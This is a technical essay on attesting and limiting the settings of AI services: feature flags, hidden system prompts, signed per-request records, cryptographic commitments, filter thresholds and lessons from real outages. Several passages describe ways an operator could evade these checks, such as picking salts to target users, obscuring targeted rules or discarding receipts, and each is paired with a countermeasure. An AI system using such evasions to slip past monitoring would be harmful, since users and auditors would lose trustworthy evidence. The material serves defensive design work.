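The bucket may not determine which prompt a user gets, though. Optimizely's *how bucketing works* describes several checks that come before the hash. The library first looks for the user on an allowlist, which forces named people into a particular group. It then looks for a stored profile from an earlier assignment and, if it finds one, returns that result immediately. Otherwise, it checks the audience conditions and then computes a bucket. If `user-3310` is on the allowlist, they can get the new prompt despite being in bucket 612.

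Stored profiles are a particular problem for attestation because they may be kept in a database outside the rule set. Anyone who can edit that database can move a user to another group without changing the digest. An attested service should either avoid stored profiles or include the relevant one in its evidence.

The operator also chooses the salt. Each salt has a one in ten chance of putting a given user in the 10% group, so an operator who wants `user-2041` there needs about ten tries on average. Putting three particular people there takes about 1,000 tries, which a computer can finish almost instantly. The published rule would contain no names and would look random. This is a poor way to single someone out in a large service, because a tenth of all users would get the same treatment. But in a service with 5,000 users, an experiment covering one bucket in 1,000 would include only about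 five people. The operator could rule this out by committing to the rest of the rule first and then taking the salt from a random number that an outside party publishes later.

### One rule set, different treatment

An operator who wants to target somebody has a much easier option, which is to write a rule that names them:

*If the account is `user-2041`, set `output_filter` to off.*

The company signs one rule set that turns the filter off for one person, adds it to a transparency log and loads it on every server. Every customer who checks the attestation gets the same digest, so comparing digests wouldn't reveal the exception. It would expose a company that signed two different rule sets and numbered both 42.

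Identical digests establish that the same rules apply to everyone, but those rules can still treat people differently, even without naming an account. If a service distinguishes 50 regions, 4 subscription plans, 25 app versions and 20 languages, there are 100,000 possible combinations. A million users would average ten per combination, but in practice they would be spread unevenly, and many combinations would contain one person or none.

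Publishing the rule set in readable form would let outsiders search for account names and suspiciously narrow conditions, but an operator could still obscure whom a rule targets. The rule could compare a hash of the account identifier with a stored digest, so that readers can see it singles somebody out but can't easily tell whom. It could also refer to a group such as `trusted-testers` whose membership list is in another database, much as Gatekeeper's rules can draw on external data.

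A ban on identifying attributes can be enforced without anyone reading the rules. The measured program that evaluates flags would receive only a few permitted attributes, such as the country and the app version, and never the account identifier. No rule could then match a specific account, and a customer could verify this by checking the program's attestation. A minimum group size would be harder to enforce because the operator supplies the user counts and could inflate them with invented accounts.

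Under the ban, a company could no longer turn on a feature for one paying customer or debug one person's problem with a flag. Percentage experiments would also lose the stable identifier they hash. The user's app could replace it with a random number from 0 to 999, which the app would keep and send with each request. With a million users, about 1,000 people would share each number. Users could pick their own group, which might bias the experiment, but the operator couldn't pick it for them. The ban could allow only a few other attributes, since combining the number with 50 regions would shrink each group of 1,000 people to about 20.

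The strongest protection is to hide the user's identity from the server. A relay run by a different company can hide the user's network address, and an anonymous token can prove that the sender has a valid account without identifying it. Rules that name accounts then have nothing to match. This also makes it harder for the operator to target someone without using flags, for instance by routing their requests to a special server, which a ban on attributes doesn't prevent. But the text of a request can reveal who wrote it, and a user can hardly be anonymous to an AI agent that reads their email.

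### A signed record for each request

Many services will keep per-user rules, and their users need evidence about their own requests. Services could provide it with an evaluation record, a signed statement of which rule set and flag values applied to one request. The format below is a proposal, and its values are invented. Most of its contents already appear in ordinary logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes the data programs record about their operation, defines feature-flag fields for these logs.

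| Field | Sample value | Closest OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-set digest | `d2e8…` | `feature_flag.version` |
| Flag name | `system_prompt` | `feature_flag.key` |
| Value | `new`, with the prompt's digest `6b1f…` | `feature_flag.result.variant` or `feature_flag.result.value` |
| Reason | Assigned by bucket | `feature_flag.result.reason` |
| Bucket | 47 | None |
| Request identifier | Hash of the request and the client's nonce, `0e77…` | None |
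| Answer digest | `a350…` | None |

According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for feature flags in events*, a program should log an event every time it evaluates a flag, even if the result hasn't changed. The event's version field can hold any stable value that uniquely identifies the rule set, so a digest would qualify. OpenFeature's *Appendix D* maps OpenFeature metadata to these fields, so existing flag libraries could supply much of the record. The OpenTelemetry event is a release candidate, and its details may still change.

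The reason field can show whether a user was targeted. OpenTelemetry uses `split` for a pseudorandom assignment and `targeting_match` for a rule or specific user targeting. A user whose record contained `targeting_match` would know to ask which rule had matched. Some software would have to change to provide a reason, since LaunchDarkly's libraries for AI applications don't return one.

An operator can edit or delete ordinary logs, so the measured settings loader should sign each record with an attested key, as it could sign notices of new settings.

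The records would be small. If each flag takes 32 bytes (24 for the name, 6 for the value and 2 for the bucket), 50 flags take 1,600 bytes. Three 32-byte digests, an 8-byte time and a 64-byte signature add 168, bringing the total to about 1.8 kilobytes per record, or 1.8 gigabytes a day at a million daily requests. If all 50 flags are on-off switches, the record can omit the names and list the values in the rule set's order. It then needs 238 bytes, with 7 for the values, 63 for the buckets and the same 168 for the digests, time and signature. Fifty separate OpenTelemetry events in plain text would be much larger, because their field names alone could take 9 kilobytes.

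The closest existing format covers a whole model response. In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, Tsyrulnikov (2026) proposes a signed receipt with hashes of the model, the request, the response and the platform's attestation document. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months. To prove that a receipt came from a TEE, the attestation must cover the signing key, and that key must sign only receipts. If the key signed other messages, someone might pass one off as a receipt.

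AIR has no fields for flags. The closest is a free-text policy version. Verifiers must reject receipts with unknown fields, so a company couldn't simply add its own. Tsyrulnikov lists the sampling settings and a separate hash for the system prompt as candidates for a later version.

Tsyrulnikov also classifies each claim in a receipt by how someone could check it, and the same approach suits an evaluation record. A user who has the rule set can recompute the bucket and the value. They can also hash their own request and the answer they received. They can't tell from the record whether the program used the value it recorded, so they depend on the measured code, or on the company if the signing key has no link to a TEE. Another IETF draft ties an AI decision to a hash of the request, signed under a key that the issuer publishes, but this proves only what the holder of that key signed.

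An auditor who arrives months later has weaker evidence than the user did. Tsyrulnikov points out that a nonce shows freshness only to the party that issued it, and that a collection of receipts doesn't show whether any are missing. An operator could keep the records of ordinary requests and discard the records of requests from people it targeted. The user's app can prevent this by refusing any answer that arrives without a valid record and by keeping its own copy.

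### Secret settings

An evaluation record may disclose more than a company wants to publish. The flag name `video_calls_beta` reveals an unreleased feature, a published threshold helps people write requests that score just under it, and many companies treat prompts as trade secrets.

A salted commitment lets a company fix a setting now and reveal it later, or never. For each flag, the company picks a long random value r and publishes

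commitment = H(r || name || setting)

It can't later claim a different setting, because no other values would give the same hash. The random value also prevents the guessing attack described earlier for a bundle's digest. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about how a company trained a model, includes a random value in its commitments to weights for the same reason.

Cryptographers often call r a salt too, but unlike the salt in the bucket formula, r has to stay secret until the company discloses the setting. Outsiders can tell when a secret prompt changed if the company keeps the same r until the setting changes, but not if it picks a new r for every release. Either way, they don't learn whether the setting is acceptable.

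A Merkle tree lets the company disclose one flag and keep the others secret. The company arranges the 50 commitments as the leaves of a tree, padded to 64, and the attested report contains the root. If a customer asks about `output_filter`, the company reveals that flag's rule, its r and six neighbouring digests, one for each level of the tree. The customer hashes upward from the leaf and checks that the result matches the attested root. Apart from the rule itself, the proof takes 224 bytes: 32 for r and 192 for the six digests. Every flag needs its own r, because revealing a shared one would let the customer start guessing the other settings.

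The customer now knows the complete rule for `output_filter` but nothing about the other flags, one of which might be called `skip_all_filters`. If the program's source is public, a reviewer can find every flag that the filtering code reads and ask the company to disclose them all. If the source is private, the customer cannot know which flags to ask about.

An auditor can read everything, including the prompts, and sign a statement about that digest. This is the only one of these methods that can catch a badly worded prompt or two rules that combine dangerously. Customers have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and the statement effectively expires at the next change, as it did for Meta's private prompts. A company could leave simpler checks to a measured program that reads each new rule set inside a TEE and attests that, for example, no condition mentions an account. It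 could keep up with thousands of changes a day, but it couldn't judge whether a prompt was manipulative.

### Linking a hidden prompt to an answer

Commitments and audits concern what the company has stored. A customer may also want proof that a particular secret prompt produced a particular answer.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signed statement that links a customer's request to the answer. If a trusted intermediary rewrites the request, for instance by adding policy instructions, it can sign a receipt that links the digests of the original and rewritten requests. Guan states that AEX does not prove the absence of hidden prompts, so a dishonest provider could add one without declaring it.

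*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for developers to prove that a public safety filter checked an agent's answer without revealing the agent's prompt. A public wrapper program that includes the filter starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The wrapper then loads the developer's agent as secret data and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the filter. For each response, the wrapper obtains a report that covers its code and a hash of the request and response.

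Jin and colleagues tested this with an agent that called GPT-5.1 through an outside service. Running in the TEE made the filters and response generation 25% to 38% slower. Each report added about 98 milliseconds, and the users' check took about 5 milliseconds. Hosting cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server they used for comparison, mainly because the TEE needed more memory.

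This arrangement proves that the filter ran, but it doesn't measure the prompt, so a developer could change the prompt between two requests and both proofs would still be valid. An easy extension to the wrapper would make the hash in each report also cover a salted commitment to the prompt, which would let customers tell whether the same hidden prompt had handled both requests. They still couldn't tell whether the developer had written the prompt to get harmful answers past the filter, a risk that Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

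A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip maker. It convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Most work on these proofs for language models concerns the model rather than its instructions. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, aims to detect providers that substitute a cheaper model or return an answer that the advertised model did not compute.

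*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also covers hidden prompts. The provider publishes a single commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The model then runs normally while the software records intermediate results. Afterwards, a separate program commits to that recording and proves that a random sample of the calculations was correct. Every proof checks the whole hidden prompt against the published commitment, so the provider can't swap the prompt and rely on the sample to miss the change. In a test on a real model, the verifier rejected a proof made with an altered system prompt, along with 12 other kinds of cheating.

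Proving one response from the test model, Qwen3-0.6B, took about 570 seconds on a professional graphics card, roughly 103 times as long as generating it. The model has about 0.6 billion weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. The proof was 8 mebibytes and took 10.8 seconds to check. Song suggests proving only about 1% of responses, selected after the provider has committed to them, which would still roughly double the total computation. If a provider used a different prompt for one person, a 1% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of that person's next 100 requests.

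The guarantee also has gaps. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the formal argument that the faster version of the proof reveals no secret information is unfinished. Most importantly, the proof shows that the provider used the committed prompt but does not restrict what that prompt contains.

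A trusted execution environment (TEE) is currently the only practical choice for a service of commercial size. Song cites measurements in which running a model in a GPU's TEE reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. A measured loader that puts a commitment to the prompt in each evaluation record would add very little further overhead.

Song's system is also a poor fit for frequent experiments. In the current implementation, changing a hidden prompt means repeating a setup proof, which took about an hour for the 0.6-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card. An experiment with two hidden prompts would presumably need two published commitments, one for each group. Users could then compare commitments and discover they were in different groups, although they could not read either prompt.

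## What does a valid signature fail to prevent, and what can limit the damage?

A signature or a commitment identifies the settings a service uses, but a company can still sign a harmful setting, or a reasonable one that crashes the code. Several major outages since 2024 began with genuine data from the companies' own systems, and a signature check would have accepted that data.

### Authentic settings that caused outages

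CrowdStrike sells security software, called a sensor, that runs inside the Windows kernel on customers' computers. The company updates the sensor with files of detection rules, which it classes as configuration data, not code. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a file it sent on 19 July 2024 contained a rule that examined the 21st in a list of inputs. The sensor supplied only 20 inputs and didn't check the length of the list, so it read past the end and crashed the computer.

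CrowdStrike had checked the file before release, but its validator relied on a definition that listed 21 inputs. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to read that input. Running the new rule in a real sensor first would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule with the component that interprets it.

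Google's outage of June 2025 was triggered by a policy with blank fields, according to Google's report, which is reproduced in full on a customer's status page (Ventrata, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025). On 29 May, engineers had added a check to Service Control, the program that decides whether to admit each request to Google Cloud. They released it region by region, but no existing policy triggered the new code, so the gradual release never tested it. The policy with blank fields was inserted on 12 June and reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

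Google (2025) attributed the policy to an automated update and said the outage lasted three hours. It listed the Vertex Gemini API, through which customers use Google's AI models, among the affected products. A rule requiring the fields to have values would have stopped the policy before it spread.

Cloudflare, which keeps Meta's transparency log, carries traffic for many websites. One of its services uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a bot. Every five minutes, a program regenerates the list of features that the model examines and sends it to the whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused the program to list many features twice. The servers had room for 200 features and normally used about 60 (Cloudflare, 2025). The new file exceeded the limit, although doubling 60 would have given only 120.

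Cloudflare's servers checked the file against the limit, but the newer version of their software crashed when the check failed. The older version kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. The second failure is more worrying for an AI service, because a filter can give wrong scores without crashing. Cloudflare could have avoided both failures by applying the limit before publishing the file, or by having servers keep the previous file when a new one failed the check.

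Records of settings might at least have shortened the outage, which disrupted most traffic for about three hours. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers initially suspected an attack. With a record of the digest of the file each server had loaded, they could have seen that the errors came and went with the bad file.

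The setting behind Cloudflare's outage of 5 December was correct. Engineers used a kill switch, a setting that disables a rule at once, to turn off an internal testing tool. They followed the standard procedure, according to Cloudflare (2025), but nobody had used the switch on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. The older software skipped the rule as intended, but failed when it looked for the result the rule would have produced. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. A range check would not have helped, because "off" was a permitted value. Testing the switch with each type of rule would have revealed the bug.

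Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, while it was making its configuration changes safer. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task for removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted. The task asked the server for blocks awaiting deletion but left the value of the pending-deletion parameter empty, and the server returned every customer's blocks. The task withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks before engineers stopped it. The server could have rejected the empty value. Even without that check, a limit on deletions per run would have reduced the damage.

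Some bad settings can pass any automatic format check. ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* reported that in a 2026 outage of nearly eight hours, a policy for adding capacity monitored a service but not the helper program beside it. The helper reached its limit, and the failure spread to other services, including GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. Every field in the policy could have had the right type and a plausible value. Finding the mistake would have taken a load test, or a reviewer who knew that the helper had its own limits.

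### Putting the limits in attested code

The publishing service should check settings against limits before release, and the server that uses them should check them too. A customer who attests the server can then verify that the limits apply, because the server's measurement covers its own checks but not those in the publishing service.

The basic tool is a schema, which lists the settings a program accepts and gives each one's type, permitted range, and whether it is required. The build can generate both the publisher's validator and the server's check from one schema file, which avoids the mismatch CrowdStrike had between 20 and 21 inputs. During a gradual release, the publisher has to validate each bundle against both the old and new schemas.

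A schema can also serve as the complete list of changeable settings. If the server rejects any name not in the schema, every other setting is a constant in the image. Meta's fixed set of environment variable names works this way.

For safeguards, engineers can go further and write code that lets a setting tighten a limit but never loosen it past a built-in value:

threshold used = min(built-in ceiling, setting)

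tools allowed = built-in list ∩ setting

The symbol ∩ means the items on both lists. If the ceiling is 0.95, a setting of 0.80 makes the filter stricter, while a setting of 1.01 leaves the threshold at 0.95. The team can move the threshold between 0.80 and 0.95 as often as it likes without a new build.

A stricter design compares each new value with the current one, so the filter can only get tighter until the server restarts. A team that typed 0.08 instead of 0.80 would block most of its answers and be unable to correct the mistake without a restart. A fixed ceiling combined with a floor, such as 0.50, to catch typing errors is usually better.

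The table sorts six common AI settings by how much freedom they need.

| Setting | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter on or off | Constant in the build | "Off" removes the protection entirely, and production servers have no regular need for it |
| Classifier's blocking threshold | Changeable up to a built-in ceiling | The team may need to tighten it within seconds, and a lower number is always stricter |
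| Tools an agent may use | Changeable by removal only | The team can withdraw a faulty tool at once, while a new tool needs testing with the code |
| Mapping from model name to weights | Choice from a built-in list of digests | The team can return to an earlier model quickly but can't load unreviewed weights |
| Temperature | Any value from 0.1 to 1.0 | Every value in the range is tolerable, and zero could crash code that divides by it |
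| System prompt | Changeable text with a maximum length, two approvals and tests of the model's answers | No schema can distinguish a good instruction from a bad one |

If the setting that enables a filter is a constant in the build, operators can't restore the service by switching the filter off when it breaks. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the server does in that situation. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the company's new policy, under which a server that receives unusable settings keeps the last good ones. If it has none, it either "fails open" and continues without the feature, or "fails closed" and stops serving the affected traffic.

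Cloudflare chose to fail open for its bot detector because admitting some bots is better for a website than going offline. Google also plans to let requests through when a quota check fails. If an AI service did the same with its output filter, it would send unfiltered answers whenever the settings were corrupt, and an attacker could trigger that deliberately. The service would be safer if it kept the last good settings, or refused to answer if it had none.

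### Testing combinations of flags

Settings that are safe separately can fail together. With 12 on-off flags there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible configurations. If a full test takes ten minutes, testing all of them on one machine takes 28 days. Using the earlier estimate, detecting a fall in answer quality from 80% to 77% correct takes 2,900 answers for one configuration and almost 12 million for all of them.

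Pairwise testing reduces the work by covering every on/off combination of any two flags. Seven configurations are enough for 12 flags. In the first, every flag is off. Each flag is on in four of the other six, and no two flags are on in the same four. This is possible because there are 15 ways to choose four configurations from six.

This covers every pair. Both flags are off in the first configuration. Any two sets of four chosen from six must overlap, so both flags are on together in at least one configuration. The sets differ but are the same size, so each flag is also on in some configuration where the other is off.

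However, seven tests cannot cover all eight combinations of three flags. Cloudflare's December outage required the older software, a rule with the action "execute", and the kill switch. A pairwise test plan could have included three tests that would all have passed: the switch on an "execute" rule in the newer software, the switch on another rule in the older software, and an "execute" rule in the older software with the switch off.

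Even pairwise testing would have improved on CrowdStrike's tests, which never tried an ordinary pattern in the 21st position. CrowdStrike now tests each field with a pattern other than the wildcard. For numeric settings, testers usually try the smallest and largest permitted values and those just outside the range, since coding mistakes often appear there.

### Proving that no permitted setting disables the filter

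For a few important properties, engineers can replace sampling with a proof that covers every configuration. A service with 12 on/off flags is in effect a family of 4,096 related programs, which researchers call a software product line. Verification tools for product lines treat each flag as an unknown and analyse the shared code once, instead of analysing each program separately.

Suppose `chat-api` no longer has an `output_filter` flag, but engineers have forgotten an old debugging shortcut. An answer skips the filter when the flags `debug` and `fast_mode` are both on. The ten other flags play no part in the decision. If s is the classifier's score for an answer and t is the threshold, the server's rule is:

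send the answer if (`debug` and `fast_mode`) or s ≤ t

The settings loader accepts a bundle only if `debug` is off and t is between 0.50 and 0.95. The claim to prove is that no permitted setting lets the server send an answer that scores above 0.95.

The server releases an answer only if `debug` is on or s ≤ t. The loader forbids turning `debug` on, so any released answer must have s ≤ t. Since t is at most 0.95, no answer with s > 0.95 can get out under any of the 2,048 permitted combinations of flags or any threshold in the range.

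A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, can do this automatically. The engineer enters the server's rule, the loader's limits and the condition s > 0.95. If the solver shows that no values satisfy all of them, the property is proved for every permitted setting. If the engineer forgets the limit on `debug`, the solver finds a counterexample, such as both flags on, a threshold of 0.80 and an answer that scores 0.99. A person might overlook the shortcut in thousands of lines of code.

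The proof holds only if its model matches the real program. Most programming languages have a number value called NaN ("not a number"), and comparing any number with it using <, > or ≤ gives "false". Suppose the loader rejects t if t < 0.50 or t > 0.95, and the filter blocks an answer if s > t. If t is NaN, the loader accepts it and the filter blocks nothing. A solver that models t as an ordinary number would miss this. Rewriting the loader's check to accept t only if 0.50 ≤ t ≤ 0.95 makes it reject NaN.

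Every answer also has to pass through the code that the proof describes, including answers the server sends before it loads its first bundle or while the classifier is unavailable. The easiest way to ensure this is to put the decision in one small function that all answers must go through. A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler works correctly, and a compiler bug contributed to Claude's degraded answers in 2025.

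Unlike a settings digest, such a proof, combined with attestation, can assure customers who accept the image that the property holds under any settings the attested code accepts, including secret flags and future bundles. The property also holds for a rule that names `user-2041`, provided the server checks the values after applying the rules for each request. If the source is private, an auditor would have to run the solver and sign the result.

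### Why the proof stops at the model

The proof treats the classifier's score as a number and doesn't establish that dangerous answers get high scores. It also doesn't restrict what the model writes in answers that score below the threshold. Like the instructions behind Grok's failures in 2025, a new system prompt can be ordinary text, and it can change those answers completely while staying within every limit in the schema.

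Extending the proof to the model would require an exact definition of an unacceptable answer, and nobody has one for qualities such as bias or manipulation. The solver would also have to account for billions of weights and every possible conversation, which current methods can't do for a large language model.

Engineers can still prove facts about the code around the model. They can show that a prompt is one of the approved texts, or that an agent can't use a tool outside the built-in list, whatever the model writes. Limiting an agent's tools may matter more than anything in its prompt.

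Evidence of how the model behaves under a new prompt has to come from tests. If a tester collects n answers and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is harmful therefore takes about 30,000 harmless answers in a row. The result applies only to questions like the ones in the test, and each new prompt needs its own test.

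### Staged release and urgent fixes

Because no check finds every fault, companies also limit how far a bad setting can spread before anyone notices. Cloudflare (2026) explains that it released software first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, but most settings changes skipped these steps. It now packages settings and releases them gradually too, and automatically reverses a change if the network's measured health worsens. CrowdStrike and Google announced similar plans after their own outages.

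A staged release might go to 1% of servers, then 10%, then 50%, with 30 minutes at each stage. If monitoring catches a fault after ten minutes, the fault has reached only 1% of servers. With an immediate release and the same ten-minute delay, it would have reached 100 times as many.

A gradual release increases the damage when the change is an urgent fix. If a filter is letting dangerous answers through, the same schedule leaves 99%, then 90%, then 50% of servers unprotected for 30 minutes each, the same exposure as leaving the whole fleet unprotected for 72 minutes. A reasonable policy is to release looser settings slowly and tighter ones quickly, but turning something off can also break a service, as the kill switch did in December. The team should use the fast route only for changes it has already tested on the current code.

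Staged release works only if something measurable goes wrong during a stage. A looser filter causes no crashes, and response times might even improve, so an AI service also has to monitor what its filters do. If a filter normally blocks 0.5% of answers and the first stage handles 10,000, the team expects about 50 blocks, give or take 7. A new threshold that cut this to 25 would stand out. With only 1,000 answers, the same change would reduce blocks from about five to two or three, which could easily be chance.

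Some faults take months to appear. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft began releasing a change to its Microsoft 365 servers in July 2026, and it caused no trouble for more than three months. On 12 November, traffic from Teams moved to servers that also handled email, at a busy time when 14% of capacity was offline. The defect then left more than 80% of the North American servers unresponsive at the peak of the outage. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) adds that a mechanism for containing such failures also failed. No practical waiting period would have caught this defect, so a team still needs a quick way to reverse a change long after its release is complete.

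### An outage caused by an expired certificate

The signing system itself can also fail. Firefox accepts only add-ons that Mozilla has signed, and in 2019 nearly all of them depended on one intermediate certificate, which linked their signatures to Mozilla's root key. The certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May. Firefox checks each user's add-ons about once a day, so they stopped working for more and more people over the following hours, although nobody had altered them.

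Mozilla knew that the certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement that it planned to deploy, but it hadn't foreseen what would happen to existing add-ons, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019). Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) reports that an earlier decision to stop checking one kind of certificate had left staff confused about whether Firefox still checked the intermediate kind. Their test plan also didn't include running the browser with a future date. A service that relies on expiry fields in its configuration bundles could run a test server with its clock set several weeks ahead, which would reveal an approaching expiry while there was time to fix it.

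The existing replacement seems not to have suited the emergency repair, which needed a new certificate with the same name and public key as the old one. Mozilla kept the root key offline for security, so an engineer had to drive to where it was stored. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), several false starts followed, each taking an hour or two of testing. Meanwhile, Mozilla had browsers stop rechecking signatures, which kept add-ons working for people whose browsers hadn't yet checked.

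Mozilla began sending out the repair less than nine hours after its staff noticed the problem, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Mozilla used Normandy, its system for browser experiments, because that was the fastest channel available. People who had opted out of experiments had to wait for a new version of Firefox.

An AI company that keeps the keys for its safety settings offline could face the same delay in replacing a faulty filter.

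### Emergency changes that leave a record

Reviews and logs add delays. In June 2025, Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, prepared a switch to disable the faulty code within 25 and finished applying it within 40. A ten-minute review would have extended the total from 40 minutes to 50, and finding a second reviewer at 3 a.m. could take much longer. Adding an entry to a transparency log normally takes little time, but the log's operator can have an outage. Meta needs a signature from Cloudflare for each new prompt, so a failure of Cloudflare's signing service could delay a correction.

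Access controls delayed repairs in both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages. Staff sign in to internal tools through Cloudflare's own security products, so when the network failed, some engineers couldn't reach the tools they needed to fix it. Cloudflare has since created backup routes into 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026.

An emergency route like this is also attractive to an attacker or a careless employee. A measured settings loader could accept an emergency bundle with one signature instead of two, but only if the values were within the built-in limits and the bundle expired after, say, two hours. If nobody else approved the change by then, the server would return to the last reviewed settings. That might bring back the original fault, so the loader should raise an alarm well before the deadline.

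An emergency change has to leave a record even if the log is unreachable. The loader could add the emergency bundle's digest to a runtime register before applying the bundle, and send the full record to the log later. An auditor who checked the server before its next restart could then see that an emergency change was made. To keep that evidence after a restart, customers' apps or an outside monitor would need to collect attestations regularly.

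Many emergencies can be handled with settings that two people approved in advance and that are built into the image as fallback bundles. One bundle might set every filter to its strictest value, and another might withdraw all of an agent's tools. Testers run the bundles on each new build. In an emergency, a single responder only has to send a signed instruction naming the fallback. The version check that stops attackers from replaying old bundles doesn't block this, because the server already has the settings and the instruction carries a new version number.

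A thief with the responder's key could use the same instruction to make the service stricter than necessary, which would harm people who depend on it, but couldn't turn a filter off. The team should also periodically activate each fallback on a few production servers, since Cloudflare's kill switch had worked in several earlier incidents but failed the first time someone used it on a different type of rule.
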